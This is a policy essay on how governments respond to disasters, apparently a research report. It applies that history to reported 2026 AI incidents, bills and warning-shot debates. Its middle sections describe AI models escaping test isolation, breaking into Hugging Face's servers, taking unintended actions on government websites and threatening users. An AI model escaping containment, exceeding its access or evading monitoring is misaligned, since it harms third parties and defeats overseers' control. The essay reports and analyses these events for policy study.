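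The ozone layer doesn't fit the list as easily. Governments wrote the strongest of these treaties to protect it when the cause of the damage was only partly settled and nobody could identify a victim. A predicted harm to every country may prompt governments to act as well as an actual one does. If so, the condition is that governments believe they share a danger, and scientists may be able to persuade them of that without a disaster.

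Governments may not always need an organisation to help them agree on a treaty. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in less than two weeks. They had years of earlier talks to draw on, and only three governments had to agree. A treaty that needs the consent of many countries probably depends more on an organisation to bring them together and prepare a text.

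The five conditions mostly describe the event and its setting. They leave out how much a treaty would burden the governments that have to accept it, which seems to matter at least as much. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed the same accident as the 1986 treaties, and the IAEA hosted both sets of talks. Governments agreed on the 1986 treaties in five months but took eight years to agree on the convention, because it dealt with how they ran their own reactors.

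That cost could count as part of political alignment, but then the condition, like Kingdon's three streams, could explain any outcome after the fact. It would be useful for prediction only if someone judged the alignment before the talks began, for example by asking which governments and industries would lose money under each proposal.

### What makes rules last

Several of the laws in this history expired, so making a rule law did not guarantee that it would last. In 1989 a gunman killed five children at a school in Stockton, California, and public anger contributed to a federal ban on new assault weapons in 1994. Congress had limited the ban to ten years, and it lapsed in 2004. The Patriot Act's expanded powers under section 215 and parts of the 2006 pandemic preparedness law also had time limits and lapsed. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA, which are not a law, have lasted for fifty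 years.

In all these examples, inaction affected whether the rule survived. Legislatures are usually slow to act, so a rule is much more likely to last if its opponents must win a vote to repeal it than if it has an expiry date and its supporters must win a vote to renew it. But expiry dates also made Congress reconsider surveillance powers that many people thought went too far, and they can persuade doubters to accept an emergency measure.

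Opponents sometimes get safety laws repealed. A man murdered 14 women at an engineering school in Montreal in 1989, and six years later Canada passed a law requiring owners to register all firearms. The registry cost far more than the government had promised, rural owners resented it, and the Conservative Party campaigned against it. In 2012 Parliament abolished it for ordinary rifles and shotguns. Rules that a US agency can issue by itself are easier to reverse than laws, as the blowout rules showed, because a new president can reverse them without a vote in Congress.

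A dedicated agency helps because its staff keep enforcing a rule after the public has forgotten the event. The NRC and the TSA have both done this for decades. But an agency can do little without staff, and news outlets reported that the White House pandemic office had almost none while it still existed in law.

Money is probably the main reason for that difference. Utilities pay for INPO and for most of the NRC's budget, so neither has to compete with hospitals or schools for tax money. The Oil Pollution Act used a tax on each barrel of oil to build a fund for cleaning up spills. Congress let the tax lapse from the end of 1994 until 2006, but the fund already held enough to keep working. Pandemic preparedness has no such source of income.

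A law can also direct money from the people it regulates to groups that oppose it. Under the 1996 agreement, Australians must show a "genuine reason" to own a gun, and the only one available to many city dwellers is membership of a shooting club. Alpers and Ghazarian point out that the Sporting Shooters' Association runs most of these clubs and wants to weaken the gun laws. It had about 50,000 members in 1996 and nearly 200,000 two decades later, and many of them have to pay its fees to keep their licences. So far the association has achieved little at the national level despite its wealth. Shooters' groups and arms dealers spent A$500,000 on the 2017 Queensland election without any noticeable effect.

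Australia's gun laws have lasted partly because many Australians now defend them. In 2018 the Liberal Party in Tasmania promised gun owners that it would relax some of the rules, then dropped the plan after a public outcry. Australians have come to see gun control as normal and often as a source of pride, so a politician who attacks it takes a risk. In the United States, flight attendants similarly defended a safety rule when they stopped the TSA from allowing pocketknives back on planes.

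Governments can create such defenders deliberately. The Oil Pollution Act provided for citizens' councils in Alaska, and the company that runs the oil terminal in Prince William Sound has to fund the one there. Its members represent fishing towns, Alaska Native groups and others harmed by the *Exxon Valdez* spill. They have a lasting reason to watch the tankers and a budget to hire experts who can tell them when protections are weakening.

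Even a failed attempt at reform can leave supporters better organised for the next one. A day after the Sandy Hook shooting, a mother in Indiana started a Facebook group that became Moms Demand Action, which joined with a group of mayors in 2014 to form Everytown for Gun Safety. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, Congress passed its first major gun-control law in almost thirty years. The law was modest, and other things had changed too, including the finances of the National Rifle Association, the main gun-rights group. Christopher Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected supporters of stricter laws to be better informed and better prepared with specific policies after each new shooting. Their opponents have also organised, and more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states have passed resolutions against enforcing gun restrictions.

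A rule can also weaken while it is officially in force. Alpers and Ghazarian report that every Australian state and territory has loosened some part of the 1996 agreement. The agreement required governments to link their gun registers immediately, so that police could trace any gun in the country. The governments promised a national register again in 2023, after a shooting in Queensland killed two police officers and a neighbour. In July 2026, according to Tonkin, they were still setting it up.

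## What governments have done after AI incidents

By early December 2026, no AI incident had done harm on the scale of Chernobyl or September 11, and none had led Congress to pass a law on the safety of the most advanced models. Official responses have varied widely. States passed binding rules within about a year of the first widely reported lawsuit over a chatbot and a child's death. After AI models broke into another company's computers, members of Congress introduced bills and the White House obtained voluntary promises. When AI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, security agencies could point to existing replacements.

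### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The breach was also a near miss for something worse, since a similar break-in at a hospital or a power company could have endangered lives.

Within about two weeks, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show such tests were safe. Most of the 15 states usually vote Republican.

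California, which Democrats run, went further. It opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November. In his complaint, Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its AI agents (models that act on their own) more than 80 times during testing, Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Bonta also accuses the company of missing obvious signs of an escape in the weeks before the break-in, and of answering subpoenas mostly with information that was already public.

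Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation, which would mean little to OpenAI unless the court counted many violations. A court order to change how the company tests its models would matter more. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published a technical report and a separate independent one, told the affected organisations, and strengthened its safeguards. Both sides could be right, since OpenAI may have been careless and its competitors may run similar tests. But a court order would bind only OpenAI, whereas after Three Mile Island the Kemeny Commission's findings about training and management led to new rules for every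 nuclear utility.

### Bills introduced two days later

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The homeland security secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve the evidence.

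The sponsors cited a second incident. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had such advanced hacking abilities that the Commerce Department used an export law to shut them down. The sponsors called using that law awkward and wanted to give the government a power designed for the purpose. The episode shows that federal officials could already take binding action against a particular model, at least when an existing law could be interpreted to cover it.

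A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, appeared on the same day. Led by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, it would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that depend on a developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Obernolte had proposed similar ideas before the incident. On 4 June, he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which included mandatory outside audits and reporting duties (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*). It would also have overridden some state AI laws for three years. One safety group said at the time that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*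 (2026)).

So Congress already had a proposal, as it did for oil tankers before the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Lieu and Moran probably had much of their text ready too, since two days is very little time to write a bill.

The shutdown requirement only partly fits what went wrong at OpenAI. The models were still in testing, and if California's account is correct, the company's main failure was that it did not notice or act on signs of an escape, and a shutdown switch doesn't help if nobody knows when to use it. In *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, Giella (2026) reports that Bill Gates similarly argued that policymakers should require monitoring instead of debating a shutdown mechanism. Gates also said AI had not reached the point where it seizes computers on its own and can't be shut down. The bill's reporting duties fit the problem better, because they would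 give regulators a record of escapes that did no serious damage.

In a poll that Lieu's office cited, 86% of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed way to shut down AI systems. But the poll came from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, and voters can support a measure without caring much whether Congress passes it. In 2013, for example, most Americans favoured background checks on gun sales, yet Congress did not expand them.

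### September's warnings and a blocked bill

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay on how AI was outpacing safety measures. Giella reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said they agreed with Amodei, and that Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have.

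These warnings from inside the industry resemble Berg's 1974 letter on recombinant DNA. But Berg and the other signers paused some of their own experiments, while the AI companies kept developing more capable models.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He wanted a law to put independent monitors inside every AI company, including those that had not volunteered. Advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory government safety standards and for Congress to leave stronger state laws in place.

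By mid-September, senators were promoting three plans. Republican John Kennedy wanted a kill switch, Republican Josh Hawley had a broader safety bill, and independent Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. None of the plans had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for passing a law before the November elections "essentially shut". Congress had little time left, and its members disagreed even within their own parties about how far to regulate.

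On 16 September, Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill at once if nobody objects. The bill was milder than the Kill Switch Act because companies, not the government, would control the switch. Touchberry (2026) reports in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* that Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked the bill by objecting. There was no vote, so we can infer little from the defeat about how many senators supported the idea.

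A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Their proposal would change far more than any earlier one. Legislators could easily picture the danger addressed by Kennedy's bill, but the Hugging Face incident had given only slight evidence of the danger that Sanders and Casar wanted to prevent.

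### From "hoax" to deadlines at the White House

President Donald Trump's position changed within weeks. On 14 September, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September, he hosted the major AI companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The White House used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Six developers signed voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but the accord contained no deadlines.

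On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action followed another incident. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. A State Department spokesman said that a model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

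The task force told AI labs to report such behaviour and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Visa applications are trivial compared with a break-in at another company, yet they prompted action within days. One likely reason is that they affected the government itself, so officials did not have to rely on a company to explain why the incident mattered.

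In early December, the task force and the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
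| End of December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

These dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word, but they mostly cover the first steps. A company could meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. A similar problem arose in aviation, where the FAA counted most of the Gore Commission's proposals as completed when few were working as planned.

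The companies may still have good reasons to cooperate. INPO's voluntary inspections of nuclear plants worked partly because the NRC and the industry's insurer backed them up. AI companies now face a lawsuit and several bills, and the Commerce Department has already used its export powers against Anthropic. This pressure gives them some reason to show that voluntary oversight works, but it could fade if the bills stall.

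Trump has not endorsed a binding law. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" of AI, though he conceded that its harmful elements need careful management.

### Outages without a culprit

In mid-November a series of technology failures disrupted email, banking and air travel in the United States. The failures increased concern about AI, although officials found no evidence of a cyberattack. Clayton said an investigation had ruled out a coordinated operation by a foreign state, and appeared before a House committee on 18 November with the homeland security secretary, according to Giella.

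The outages might help AI legislation anyway, as the TWA 800 accident helped anti-terrorism proposals. But a law justified by a mistaken explanation is easier to attack once the facts are known, and the Hugging Face incident is already a better-documented reason to act.

### Three stronger bills after the elections

In the November elections, Democrats won control of the House and the Senate, starting in January 2027. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Newsweek that voters had rejected the big technology companies. His group's polling found that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. But Steinhauser is an advocate, and voters had many other reasons for choosing a party.

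Supporters of regulation soon had much more detailed bills. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published an outline of what became the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In the first week of December they released a full draft, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

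| Bill | Who tests models | Main requirement | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Two Democrats and a Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing a model | Led by a Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Led by a Democrat |

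Of the three, the SAFE AI Act best fits the Hugging Face incident. Under the act, evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before public release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people or organisations. If the law had been in force, Hugging Face might have had a clear claim against OpenAI.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, limit how quickly a company's models gain new capabilities. CAISI could require a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. No earlier bill had tried to control the pace of development directly. Those powers will be controversial because they could slow American companies while foreign competitors continue.

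Another weakness is that most of the act's provisions would take effect 18 months after it passed, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost immediately. Companies and regulators need some time to prepare, but developers could release several new generations of models in those 18 months.

The debate had also shifted since June. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan wrote before the incident would have suspended some state laws, but none of the December bills would override stronger state rules. This change was a gain for safety campaigners, but it may have lost them Republican support. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, has not formally joined the revised one, though Trahan says they are still talking.

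It is hard to say how much of this change came from Hugging Face, because the public warnings, Anthropic's disclosures, the outages and the elections all came between the June draft and the December bills. These events may have had a combined effect, as O'Donovan found for repeated floods in American states.

None of the three bills can become law quickly. They expire when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Before the elections, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties might cooperate, but the bills have only one Republican sponsor, which is far from enough support to override a veto.

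### State laws written before the incident

California, New York and Illinois each have a law on the most advanced AI models. Legislators passed all three before the Hugging Face incident, though the laws can look like responses to it because the states are carrying them out while Congress debates the incident.

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans, protects whistleblowers, and makes companies report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

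New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with wording copied from California's law, according to Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline*. Later that month she signed a compromise, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

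Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* shows that Illinois legislators passed SB 315 before OpenAI's disclosure too. The governor signed it in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The audits start in 2028, and the companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors well before then.

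Experts' predictions and earlier political disputes did more to produce these laws than any particular incident did. Like the first limits on CFCs, the laws show that governments can act on a forecast. The incident may still have helped keep them in force by making it harder for Congress to suspend state rules without replacing them with strong federal ones.

The Hugging Face incident also exposed a gap in California's law. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to evade monitoring, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore argue that it had no duty to report a break-in that hurt nobody. The Chernobyl notification treaty also leaves out near misses.

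Bonta's lawsuit reportedly relies on older California laws against unfair competition and public nuisances, which are broad enough to cover a new kind of harm but set no specific rules for testing AI. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI policy in other states and abroad. Reading SB 53's reporting rules broadly would be one way to include near misses without waiting for a new law.

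### Chatbots and children

States acted faster on chatbots. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that the suit alleged ChatGPT had guided him towards suicide, and that Bonta, the state's attorney general, thought OpenAI had responded well to his concerns about children's safety.

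The lawsuits gave legislators identifiable victims and parents willing to speak publicly. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission questioned seven companies about their chatbots, and parents testified to a Senate subcommittee.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, was one of the first laws to result. A state senator introduced it three months after the Florida suit, and the Florida boy's mother campaigned for it. Companies that offer companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also send a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that the user should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York had passed a similar law a few months earlier, and its attorney general enforces it.

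A broader California bill would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the company could show that they were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter* (2025) quotes the bill's description of giving children chatbots without adequate protections as "a reckless social experiment". The governor vetoed the bill, saying that it might in effect ban minors from using such products, on the same day he signed the narrower SB 243. Both bills came from the same legislature and responded to the same deaths, so the different outcomes suggest that a narrow remedy improved a bill's chances. But SB 243 may also protect fewer children, since companies can follow it without major changes to their products.

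Oregon and Idaho followed with new chatbot laws in 2026, according to LexBlog. The two states have very different politics, which is further evidence that protecting children from chatbots is less divisive than regulating AI in general. Congress moved more slowly. In December 2025 a House subcommittee advanced over a dozen bills on online harm to children, some covering chatbots, but members disagreed about whether federal rules should replace state ones (Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

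The White House has tried to discourage state AI laws, though its December 2025 order on the subject said that its proposals for Congress should leave child safety laws alone. But officials soon said they were "categorically opposed" to a Utah transparency bill that its Republican sponsor had presented as a child safety measure, according to Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*. Presenting an AI bill as a child safety measure evidently does not guarantee it the same treatment as a law about chatbots and suicide.

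### Weaknesses in cryptography

The most recent case has harmed nobody so far. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. Hashim and colleagues report that after the disclosures, the National Security Agency urged an immediate move to newer encryption standards.

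Those standards already existed because experts had long expected that a powerful quantum computer could break much of today's encryption. The US standards agency NIST began a public competition for replacements in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. In a joint statement, the companies say the weaknesses do not affect these standards. Governments therefore had a tested remedy for a problem they had not foreseen, and agencies only had to tell people to adopt it sooner.

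Adopting it is still a large task. Organisations have to find every place where their software and equipment use the old methods, and the US government had planned to take until 2035 to finish its own switch. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to finish theirs in the first half of 2027. Companies and governments can switch without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is, one of the disputes that have held up the safety bills.

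The two companies have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods. This secrecy does less harm than secrecy did before Chernobyl, because the details could help attackers, and organisations can protect themselves without knowing them. But it makes it hard for outsiders to judge how urgent the problem is. Britain's cybersecurity agency helped somewhat by confirming that the discovery was real and saying it saw no immediate threat, The Record reported.

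### Grading the responses

The grades are provisional, since most of these responses are only months old.

| Incident | Response | Grade | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Congress | 1 | Bills introduced, none passed |
| Hugging Face break-in | State attorneys general | 1 | California's lawsuit pending |
| Hugging Face and later incidents | White House accord and task force | 2 | First deadlines due on 31 December |
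| Harm to children from chatbots | California's SB 243 | 3 | In force |
| Harm to children from chatbots | New York's chatbot law | 4 | In force |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | US and British security agencies | 2 | Agencies urging a faster switch |

California's chatbot law rates lower than New York's because it relies mainly on lawsuits by people who have been harmed. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models has no grade because it was a decision about one company, not a general rule. A court could raise the second grade by ordering OpenAI to change its testing, but other developers would still have no binding rule.

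## What the record implies for future AI incidents

Many people called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). AI writers had already argued for years about such events, with some expecting them to push governments into action and others thinking governments would ignore them or respond badly. History gives both sides some support, but it most clearly supports preparing measures in advance, because governments usually adopt ones that someone has already worked out.

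### Why a disaster might move governments

The hopeful argument starts from Three Mile Island. The accident turned many supporters of nuclear power against it and led people without an opinion to form one. The share of Americans with no opinion on building more reactors fell from over 20% to under 10%, according to *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* (2022). In the first week, television networks gave the accident 40% of their evening news coverage. Few viewers understood reactors, and 36% of people in a *New York Times* poll expected a mushroom cloud. This confusion seems to have made people more afraid.

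The public might react to an AI disaster much as it did to the Three Mile Island accident. Many Americans distrust large technology companies, as they distrusted the nuclear industry in the 1970s, and AI, like nuclear power, is a poorly understood danger that can seem alien. *Lessons from Three Mile Island* admits that a single case is weak evidence, and that AI companies may have more influence than nuclear companies had.

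The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also expects a strong reaction but fears it would go too far. In *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025), CNAS cites an analysis that links Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and warns that a similar backlash against AI could leave the United States behind its competitors. Three Mile Island may explain only part of that fall, since American utilities had begun cancelling reactors before the 1979 accident.

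Public alarm was also only one cause of the reforms after Three Mile Island. The NRC already licensed every reactor and could write new rules without Congress. No US agency has comparable power over AI, so even after a large change in public opinion, new rules would have to pass Congress, where a proposal for background checks on gun sales failed despite majority support.

### Why it might change little

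Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, drew the opposite lesson from COVID-19 in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). He compared AI with gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Few scientists do this work and no large industry depends on it, so governments should have found it easy to restrict after a pandemic. Yet campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". Soares expected governments to do even worse on AI, because its danger is more abstract and it has enormous economic interests behind it.

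This example is weaker than it was in 2022, because the US government has since restricted funding for such experiments. But the virologist Wain-Hobson writes in *Caring, the problem within* that it took 13 years to get this far, and that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not followed. A delay that long would be much more serious for AI.

Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied to Soares that COVID-19 is only one example, and that a government can fail at an easy task but succeed at a harder one. Others in the discussion suggested nuclear weapons as an example of such a success. Governments have kept most countries from acquiring them, which was probably harder than restricting a few virologists would have been.

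One participant recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's less encouraging conclusion that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". CFCs fit this description once manufacturers expected substitutes, but AI does not. Low demand also doesn't guarantee quick action, since few people wanted gain-of-function research and governments still took years to restrict it.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky also argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes first. They conclude that any disaster people survive would probably involve a weaker system. Developers could then blame whoever misused that system, or say that a smarter model would have refused to help, and in either case argue for building more advanced AI.

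The argument is weaker if abilities develop unevenly. A model might be very good at hacking but poor at judging whether it will get caught, and so attempt something serious and fail. The Hugging Face break-in shows that models can escape a test and attack a real company while people can still stop them.

A warning shot could also matter without changing any law. AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger replied to Soares's post that they mainly hoped a warning shot would influence AI companies. The biologists' pause of 1974 shows that a field can restrain itself, but AI companies have so far promised only audits and better safeguards.

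### Whether people would recognise the warning

The writer Gwern goes further and argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By Gwern's definition, nothing bad happens in a warning shot, so people who doubt the danger can dismiss it as a minor bug. In 2023, for example, a Microsoft chatbot that called itself Sydney threatened its users. It couldn't carry out the threats, so many people found them funny. Someone who promises to take AI risk seriously after a warning shot therefore hasn't committed to being convinced by any particular event.

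The research on near misses supports Gwern's view, since people are often reassured when a disaster is narrowly avoided. But an event can cause alarm without doing detectable harm, as Three Mile Island did when the public saw it as a serious accident. Events that harm people are also harder to dismiss.

People drew different conclusions from the Hugging Face incident. Observers told Booth that it was the first real case of AI escaping human control. Five days later, the legal scholar Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* that the real lesson was how self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong remedies.

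Even a much worse event might not persuade sceptics. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study which found that sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk of a final catastrophe only from 0.10% to 0.25% after AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. But a 0.25% risk, or 1 in 400, would still justify strict rules, so governments may not have to wait until sceptics think a catastrophe is likely.

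### Who is ready when it happens

Many AI policy writers therefore think a warning shot would mainly help people who had prepared for it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the US officials who used September 11 to justify invading Iraq. Politicians who were ready could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, even if a much weaker system had caused the disaster.

Preparation can also speed a technology up, as it did after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. Vannevar Bush, who had directed US wartime research, had proposed a National Science Foundation with an initial budget of $33.5 million, but Congress gave it $3.5 million for its first full year. After Sputnik, Americans feared that they were falling behind, and by 1959 the foundation's budget was three times what it had been before the launch. An AI disaster might also speed up development if the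 people with the best plans wanted that.

Political allies matter as well as plans. *Lessons from Three Mile Island* notes that nuclear power had similar levels of public support in several countries, but its opponents did better in Germany, Finland and the United States, where they had allied with other movements or parties, than in France. Alliances can also drive supporters away. If AI safety campaigners allied mainly with left-wing groups, they might lose conservatives.

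In 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland made a rough estimate of how much warning shots might help. He multiplied four guesses:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least one warning shot happens | 75% |
| People worried about AI risk have a good plan | 50% |
| They have enough influence to carry it out | 35% |
| The plan then turns a disaster into a good future | 5% |

The result is about 0.66%. Preparation could mainly improve the second and third steps, and raising both to 100% would increase the result to 3.75%, almost six times as high. The numbers are quick guesses, but they show why someone could value preparation highly and still expect most warning shots to achieve little.

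Preparation has failed before, as it did in the vote on background checks after Sandy Hook. Campaigners can also lose credibility if they treat every small incident as proof of catastrophe.

### Acting without a disaster

Some campaigners object to waiting for a disaster. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which wants to pause development of the most advanced AI. In *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, Elmore (2025) calls hoping for a disaster callous and expects that a real one would mostly cause confusion.

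Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames faulty software. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest. People would understand such an event only if someone had already explained the danger to them, so Elmore thinks campaigners should do so now. Elmore's own warning shot was ChatGPT, which showed without a disaster that computers could hold a conversation.

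Others add that politicians have a personal reason to act early, since an AI catastrophe could kill them too. Governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, but that understanding led them to build the weapons. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but could not agree on the terms.

The responses to recombinant DNA and ozone depletion are better precedents for acting early, as are the state AI laws that predate the Hugging Face incident. But the DNA and ozone efforts succeeded with advantages that AI may lack, such as a small number of laboratories or affordable substitutes.

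One reply to Elmore is that engineers need real accidents to learn from, as aircraft designers do, because research can anticipate only some failures. That is a good reason to investigate accidents thoroughly, but it doesn't make them desirable. Engineers can learn many of the same lessons from near misses, if companies report them.

### Eight criteria for an effective warning shot

In August 2026, AI safety researchers who want to halt work on superintelligence proposed eight criteria that a warning shot must meet to lead to an effective response. Earlier cases support some of these criteria better than others.

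| Criterion | Meaning | Earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Past events can't test this |
| Timely | There is still time to prevent something worse | Governments limited CFCs before most of the possible damage |
| Visceral | The event makes a strong impression | Pictures of oiled animals helped after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, but a scientific theory was enough for the first bans on CFC sprays |
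| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | COVID-19 developed slowly, but so did the avian influenza that led Congress to fund preparedness |
| Unexpected | It changes what people believe | A politician predicted that a massacre in Tasmania would change Australia's gun laws, and it did |
| Attributed to AI | People blame AI, rightly or wrongly | Chernobyl's fallout was easy to trace, but TWA 800 led to anti-terrorism measures although it was an accident |
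| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Italy closed its reactors, but Three Mile Island led to safer operation without a ban |
| Response available | A workable policy already has well-placed supporters | Every strong response had at least part of a remedy ready, but so did the failed one after Sandy Hook |

The record does not support treating all eight as necessary. Governments have responded to slow dangers and to disasters that people saw coming, though suddenness and surprise probably help. Backlash matters mainly to people who want to stop AI development. Regulators could require better testing and monitoring even if most voters remained enthusiastic about AI.

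The last criterion has the strongest historical support. The researchers left it out when they applied the list to possible events because it depends more on what people have prepared than on the event itself.

### A cyberattack on infrastructure

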